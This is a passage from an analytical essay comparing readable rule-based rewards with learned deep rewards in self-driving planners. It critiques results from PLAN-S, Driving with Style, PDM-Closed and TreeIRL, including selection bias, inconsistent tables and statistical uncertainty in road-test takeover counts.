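Qiu and colleagues made a more direct swap in PLAN-S. They started from WoTE, a planner that predicts how the scene would develop under each of 256 candidate trajectories and scores the candidates with a learned reward. They froze its main network and added a cost map, which is a grid of the road seen from above with costs in each cell. A trajectory's cost c is the average cost along its waypoints, and it changes the reward as follows:

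new reward = old reward + λ × log(1 − σ(c))

Here σ turns c into a number between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much the map matters. If λ is 1, a trajectory with a cost of −2 loses 0.13 points, one with a cost of 0 loses 0.69, and one with a cost of 2 loses 2.13. The map therefore barely affects trajectories over clear road but can rule out one that passes close to another vehicle.

The table shows results on the NAVSIM benchmark, where PDMS is the rule-based driving score from 0 to 100.

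| Cost map | PDMS | Time-to-collision score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.29 | 94.9 |
| Hand-written | 89.36 | 97.7 |
| Hand-written plus learned correction | 88.88 | 97.5 |
| Learned | 89.07 | 97.5 |

Nearly all of the 1.07-point rise in the total score comes from keeping a safer time gap from other road users. The hand-written map raised the time-to-collision score by 2.8 points. That score makes up five twelfths of the total, so it accounts for about 1.2 points before the multipliers reduce it slightly.

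The learned map scored 0.29 points lower than the hand-written one. That is less than the standard deviation of 0.56 that *NAVSIM* found between training runs of one planner, but freezing most of the network probably reduces this variation. Qiu and colleagues also trained a version of the learned map without its supervision signal, which scored 89.11, and one without its driving-style input, which scored 89.14. Both scores are very close to the full version's 89.07. Only repeated runs could show whether the 0.29-point difference is real, and the researchers leave those to future work.

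The combined map shows that a larger model can do worse than a smaller one it contains. It could have matched the hand-written map by learning a correction of zero, but it scored 0.48 points lower.

Neither variant has a fully readable reward, because both keep WoTE's deep reward. The learned map is partly readable, with named channels for moving obstacles, off-road areas, static obstacles and preferred lanes. The costs from the first three are added with a weight of 1, and the preferred-lane value is subtracted. An engineer can see which channel raised a trajectory's cost, but not why the network gave a cell its value. The experiment therefore compares two cost terms inside a deep system, using a score made up of hand-written rules.

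### Why the hard scenes need care

Qiu and colleagues then split the scenes by how well WoTE had done on them without a cost map. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Difficulty for WoTE | Scenes | No map | Hand-written | Learned | Learned minus hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (below 70) | 990 | 24.18 | 39.27 | 56.47 | +17.20 |
| Medium (70 to 90) | 2,961 | 85.74 | 85.89 | 83.63 | −2.26 |
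| Easy (90 or more) | 8,196 | 96.95 | 96.66 | 94.62 | −2.04 |

They conclude that the learned map is better suited to hard scenes, where a fixed rule can't adapt to the context. That may be true, but sorting scenes by the baseline's own score would produce this pattern even if the learned map had no special strength in hard scenes.

Suppose planners A and B are equally good. Each scores 0 in a random 8 per cent of scenes and 95 in the rest, so both average 87.4. If we label the scenes where A scored 0 as "hard", A averages 0 on them and B averages 87.4. On the other scenes, A averages 95 and B averages 87.4. B appears to be far better in hard scenes and slightly worse in easy ones, although the only difference is that the two planners fail in different scenes.

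A variant that changes more of the baseline's choices benefits more from this effect. The learned map moved the score further from the baseline than the hand-written map did in every group. From hard to easy, the learned map changed the score by +32.3, −2.1 and −2.3 points, compared with +15.1, +0.2 and −0.3 for the hand-written map. Some of the learned map's lead on hard scenes is therefore probably due to the sorting.

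The same problem affects another of their results. Picking whichever of the two maps did better in each scene would raise the average to 91.78, which Qiu and colleagues take as evidence that the maps complement each other. But picking the better of planners A and B in each scene of the example would raise the average from 87.4 to 94.4, even though neither planner has any particular strength.

The published figures are also inconsistent. Weighted by the number of scenes, the averages of the three groups match the reported overall scores for no map (88.29) and the hand-written map (89.36). For the learned map, the weighted average is 88.83, but the reported score is 89.07. Using 88.83 would increase the hand-written map's overall lead from 0.29 to 0.53 points.

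A larger problem is that two tables disagree about how the hand-written map scored in the 990 hard scenes. The table of difficulty groups gives an average of 39.27, but according to the separate breakdown of those scenes, the average can't be higher than 29.6. A car that leaves the drivable area scores zero for the scene, and with the hand-written map it stayed inside that area in 41.4 per cent of them. Time to collision and comfort make up seven twelfths of the score, so they can add at most 7/12 × 41.4 = 24.2 points to the average. Progress makes up the other five twelfths and averaged 13.0, so it can add at most 5/12 × 13.0 = 5.4. At least one of the tables must be wrong, so the 17-point lead is too uncertain to use as an estimate of what a learned cost gains in difficult traffic.

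### Learning the weights of a readable reward

A network that replaces a hand-tuned formula may owe part of its advantage to learning from data. Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving with Style*, isolated the benefit of learning by keeping the reward as a weighted sum of 12 features and changing only the weights. Their planner generated about 4,000 trajectories per planning cycle. An expert tuned one set of weights for general driving, and inverse reinforcement learning adjusted them to match a human driver.

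Learning from the expert's initial weights reduced the average distance between the planner's chosen trajectory and the human's path by 22 per cent on straight test roads and 4 per cent on curvy ones. Learning from random initial weights reduced it by 73 per cent on straight roads and 43 per cent on curvy ones, but random weights are an easy baseline to improve on.

Part of the improvement over the expert's weights also comes from specialisation, because the researchers learned separate weights for straight and curvy roads, while the expert's weights had to work on both.

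In *Driving Style Encoder*, Rosbach and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the weights of a 15-feature sum: one fixed set, several sets that an algorithm learned by grouping similar demonstrations, and a network that produced new weights in every cycle. During training on recorded drives in Hamburg, the expected distance to the human's path fell by 60 per cent with the fixed set, 74 per cent with the several learned sets and 78 per cent with the network.

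Those percentages favour the network more than they should, because the network and the grouped weights both started out with high distances. Suppose one method reduces the distance from 10 to 2.2 and another from 5 to 2.0. The reductions are 78 and 60 per cent, but the second method ends up closer to the human.

The test drives allow a better comparison. They covered four situations, with about 190 to 230 planning cycles in each. The fixed weights in the last column were learned separately for each situation, so someone had to specify which situation the planner was in.

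| Situation | Network compared with grouped weights | Network compared with fixed weights for that situation |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp turn | 21% closer to the human | About the same |
| Stopping, starting and turning | 21% closer | About the same |
| Stopping and starting | About the same | 13% closer |
| Following a lane | Further away | Further away |

The network clearly outperformed grouped weights in two situations and situation-specific weights in only one. It did worst in the simplest situation, where its weights varied a lot from cycle to cycle. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the simpler rewards were overfitted to straight roads, and note that the network performed more evenly across the four situations.

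A short, readable rule might choose among four fixed sets of weights by checking for a bend or a traffic light. If the rule recognised the situation correctly, the resulting reward would nearly match the network on these drives and beat it in lane following. The network would be more useful on roads that don't fit neatly into the four categories, but this test didn't cover such roads.

Both studies measure similarity to one human drive, which is weak evidence of good driving. The simulation returned the car to the human's position after every planning cycle, so errors couldn't build up. The researchers also switched off prediction of other road users' movements, so the results don't show how well the car would drive in traffic.

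### Rule-based planners against learned ones

The best-known success of a readable score in driving is PDM-Closed, a planner that Daniel Dauner and colleagues published in 2023. It proposes several ways of following the lane, simulates each, and picks the one with the highest rule-based score. It outperformed the learned planners of the time in nuPlan's closed-loop tests. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) cite this work when they write that learned planners have struggled to live up to their promise.

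These planners differed in much more than their rewards. Many of the learned planners imitated human trajectories directly and had no reward. PDM-Closed could simulate the results of its proposals before choosing one, and its score closely resembled the one used in the test. Its success shows that a readable score combined with simulation can beat direct imitation. Measuring G would require keeping PDM-Closed's proposals and simulation and replacing only its score with a deep reward.

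The Intelligent Driver Model, an even simpler rule that follows the car ahead by a formula and scores no trajectories, came close to DriveIRL on collisions. On the 3,000 scenarios in DriveIRL's final test, its collision value was 0.005, compared with 0.003 for DriveIRL without its filter. If these are shares of scenarios, the counts are about 15 and 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rule drove much less like a human, with an average path error of 4.48 compared with 2.35. So a deep reward may make a car drive more like a person without making it measurably safer in ordinary traffic.

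Learned planners have improved since 2023. Tomov and colleagues report that Gigaflow surpassed the previous best results on several driving benchmarks. Gigaflow is a policy trained by self-play, in which the same policy controls every car in the simulation. The original code was not available, so they built their own version. Their version did poorly in their tests, leaving the drivable area in 11 per cent of scenarios and scoring 0.38 for comfort, while most of the other planners scored above 0.9.

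The reward that trains a policy can be a short formula, so even if Gigaflow is better than any rule-based planner, that isn't evidence against readable rewards. A deep policy trained on a readable reward could beat PDM-Closed by learning to anticipate other drivers, without any change in how either system scores its behaviour.

### Neural cost volumes and structured costs

Planners that start from sensor data also differ in how they compute costs. Wenyuan Zeng and colleagues' Neural Motion Planner (NMP, 2019) predicts a cost volume, a cost for every place at every future moment. It is trained to give the human driver's trajectory a lower cost than the alternatives, by a margin. MP3 (2021), by Sergio Casas and colleagues, first predicts which places other road users will occupy and how they will move, then derives its costs from those predictions. P3 (2020) also based its costs on predicted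 occupancy.

The difference affects what an engineer can check. If MP3 gives a place a high cost because it predicts a cyclist there, the engineer can compare that prediction with where the cyclist went. A high cost in NMP's volume might reflect a cyclist, a kerb or a habit of the drivers in the training data. Phan-Minh and colleagues also point out that such a map assumes a trajectory's cost is the sum of the costs along it. Two trajectories through the same places at the same moments therefore get the same cost, even if one is jerkier in between.

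Comparing NMP with MP3 would not isolate the effect of this difference, because the systems also differ in their perception networks and training methods. Published results on nuScenes show how large the effects of other differences can be. Qiu and colleagues list an average collision rate of 1.51 per cent for ST-P3, a 2022 planner that combines hand-crafted and learned costs. ResWorld, a 2026 planner with no explicit cost map, has a rate of 0.17 per cent when it also receives the car's own motion as input.

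Most of ST-P3's ninefold disadvantage in collision rate must come from something other than having a cost that people can partly inspect, because ResWorld's collision rate fell when Qiu and colleagues added their map with four named channels. The rate was 0.157 per cent without the map, 0.137 with it, and 0.111 when the map also depended on the car's motion and driving style.

The improvement may not come from naming the channels. The map also gave the planner extra parameters and training labels for obstacles and lanes, which a map with unnamed channels could have used too. The test scored plans against recordings from 150 scenes, so it did not measure what would happen if the car followed those plans.

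### TreeIRL in simulation

TreeIRL is the most informative whole-planner study because two of the planners it compares use the same search and hand-weighted reward, but only one also has a deep reward. Tomov and colleagues developed TreeIRL at Motional, the company behind DriveIRL, for following a lane at a suitable speed behind other vehicles.

The planner can change the car's acceleration in five ways every half second over eight seconds, which gives about 150 billion possible sequences. Monte Carlo tree search explores a small part of them. It extends a tree of possible futures one action at a time, mostly exploring the branches with the highest reward so far. After 400 rounds, the simple version of the planner selects the most promising trajectory. TreeIRL instead takes 100 promising trajectories, and a deep scorer trained on 1,360 hours of human driving picks the most human-like one.

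Speed is one reason for this division of work. The car needed a plan within 100 milliseconds. The tree search took about 690 milliseconds when it used a network to simulate each possible future, compared with 10 milliseconds for the Intelligent Driver Model. The deep scorer is fast enough because it evaluates only the 100 trajectories on the shortlist.

The search reward is a readable sum of penalties for jerk, acceleration, missing the speed limit, colliding and following too closely, with a bonus for stopping close enough to the vehicle ahead. An engineer can find an oddity in it by working through the formula by hand. A gap of half a metre incurs a penalty of 10 × (0.5 − 2)² = 22.5 points per step, before scaling. The collision penalty is 10 times the squared difference in speed. If the car overlaps the vehicle ahead at exactly the same speed, the collision penalty is therefore zero, and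 the small-gap penalty no longer applies. A car can hardly get there without first incurring one of the two penalties, so this may never have mattered on the road.

The table gives results from 7,051 nuPlan scenarios and from a subset of 134 in which another car cut in abruptly.

| Measure | Tree search only | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress, all scenarios | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
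| Comfort, all scenarios | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Collision rate, cut-ins | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Comfort, cut-ins | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

All four planners had a collision rate of about 0.01 across all scenarios. In the cut-ins, adding the deep scorer to the tree search reduced collisions from about 42 to 25. The p-value is about 0.05 if the two planners never crashed in the same scenario, and any overlap would lower it. Adding the scorer also slowed driving slightly, with progress falling from 0.96 to 0.92.

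DriveIRL had the most collisions in the cut-ins, although it also uses a deep scorer. It chooses from a fixed list of candidates, and Tomov and colleagues found that sometimes none suited the situation. The safety filter roughly halved its collisions but made the ride less comfortable. The choice of candidates therefore mattered at least as much as having a deep reward.

### TreeIRL on the road

The researchers then put the four planners in self-driving cars on public roads in Las Vegas. The takeover counts below are calculated from the published distances.

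| Measure | Tree search only | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 115.8 | 64.3 | 87.9 | 268.4 |
| Safety takeovers | 15 | 45 | 13 | 15 |
| Miles per safety takeover | 7.68 | 1.43 | 6.76 | 17.89 |
| Miles per jerky event noted by the test team | 2.83 | 6.43 | 2.20 | 13.42 |
| Miles per brake tap in the car's data | 1.08 | 0.43 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

TreeIRL drove 2.3 times as far per takeover as the tree search alone. Each had only 15 takeovers, so the 95 per cent interval for that ratio is wide, from about 1.1 to 5.1. The deep scorer probably helped, but it is uncertain by how much. Tomov and colleagues describe TreeIRL's safety as about two orders of magnitude better than DriveIRL's. That is true of failures to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, of which DriveIRL had 25 and TreeIRL none. For all safety takeovers together, TreeIRL was better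 by a factor of 12.5.

The interval assumes that all the planners faced equally difficult traffic. An earlier test in the same study gives reason to doubt this. DriveIRL, using the same trajectory-smoothing software, averaged 1.57 miles per brake tap over 40.8 miles in that test, compared with 0.43 in the main one. If driving conditions can change one planner's result nearly fourfold, they could also produce a twofold difference between two planners that drove at different times.

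The test team's notes from the car showed a much larger difference between the planners than the instrument data did. The team noted jerky driving 4.7 times less often per mile with TreeIRL than with the tree search alone, without the deep scorer, but the rate of brake taps was almost the same. A classifier detected harsh braking every 9.59 miles with TreeIRL and every 8.91 miles with the tree search alone. The team may have noticed discomfort that the instruments did not detect, or their expectations may have affected their notes if they knew which planner was driving. When the researchers replayed the takeovers in simulation, a substantial number would not have ended in a collision.

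Comparing the tree search with TreeIRL doesn't give a value for G, because the deep scorer was added to the readable reward instead of replacing it. The scorer also had more information, because it uses a learned description of the whole scene, while the search reward uses the car's own motion, the vehicle ahead, the speed limit and the next stopping point. The scorer learned from human driving, whereas the researchers set the search weights by hand. Any of these differences could explain why there were fewer takeovers.

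Testing one more planner would separate the explanations better. It would choose among the same 100 shortlisted trajectories, but score them with a weighted sum or additive model that uses named features of the surrounding traffic and is trained on the same 1,360 hours. If TreeIRL still had one takeover per 18 miles, about 840 miles with each scorer would be enough to detect a halving or doubling of that rate with the usual 80 per cent power.
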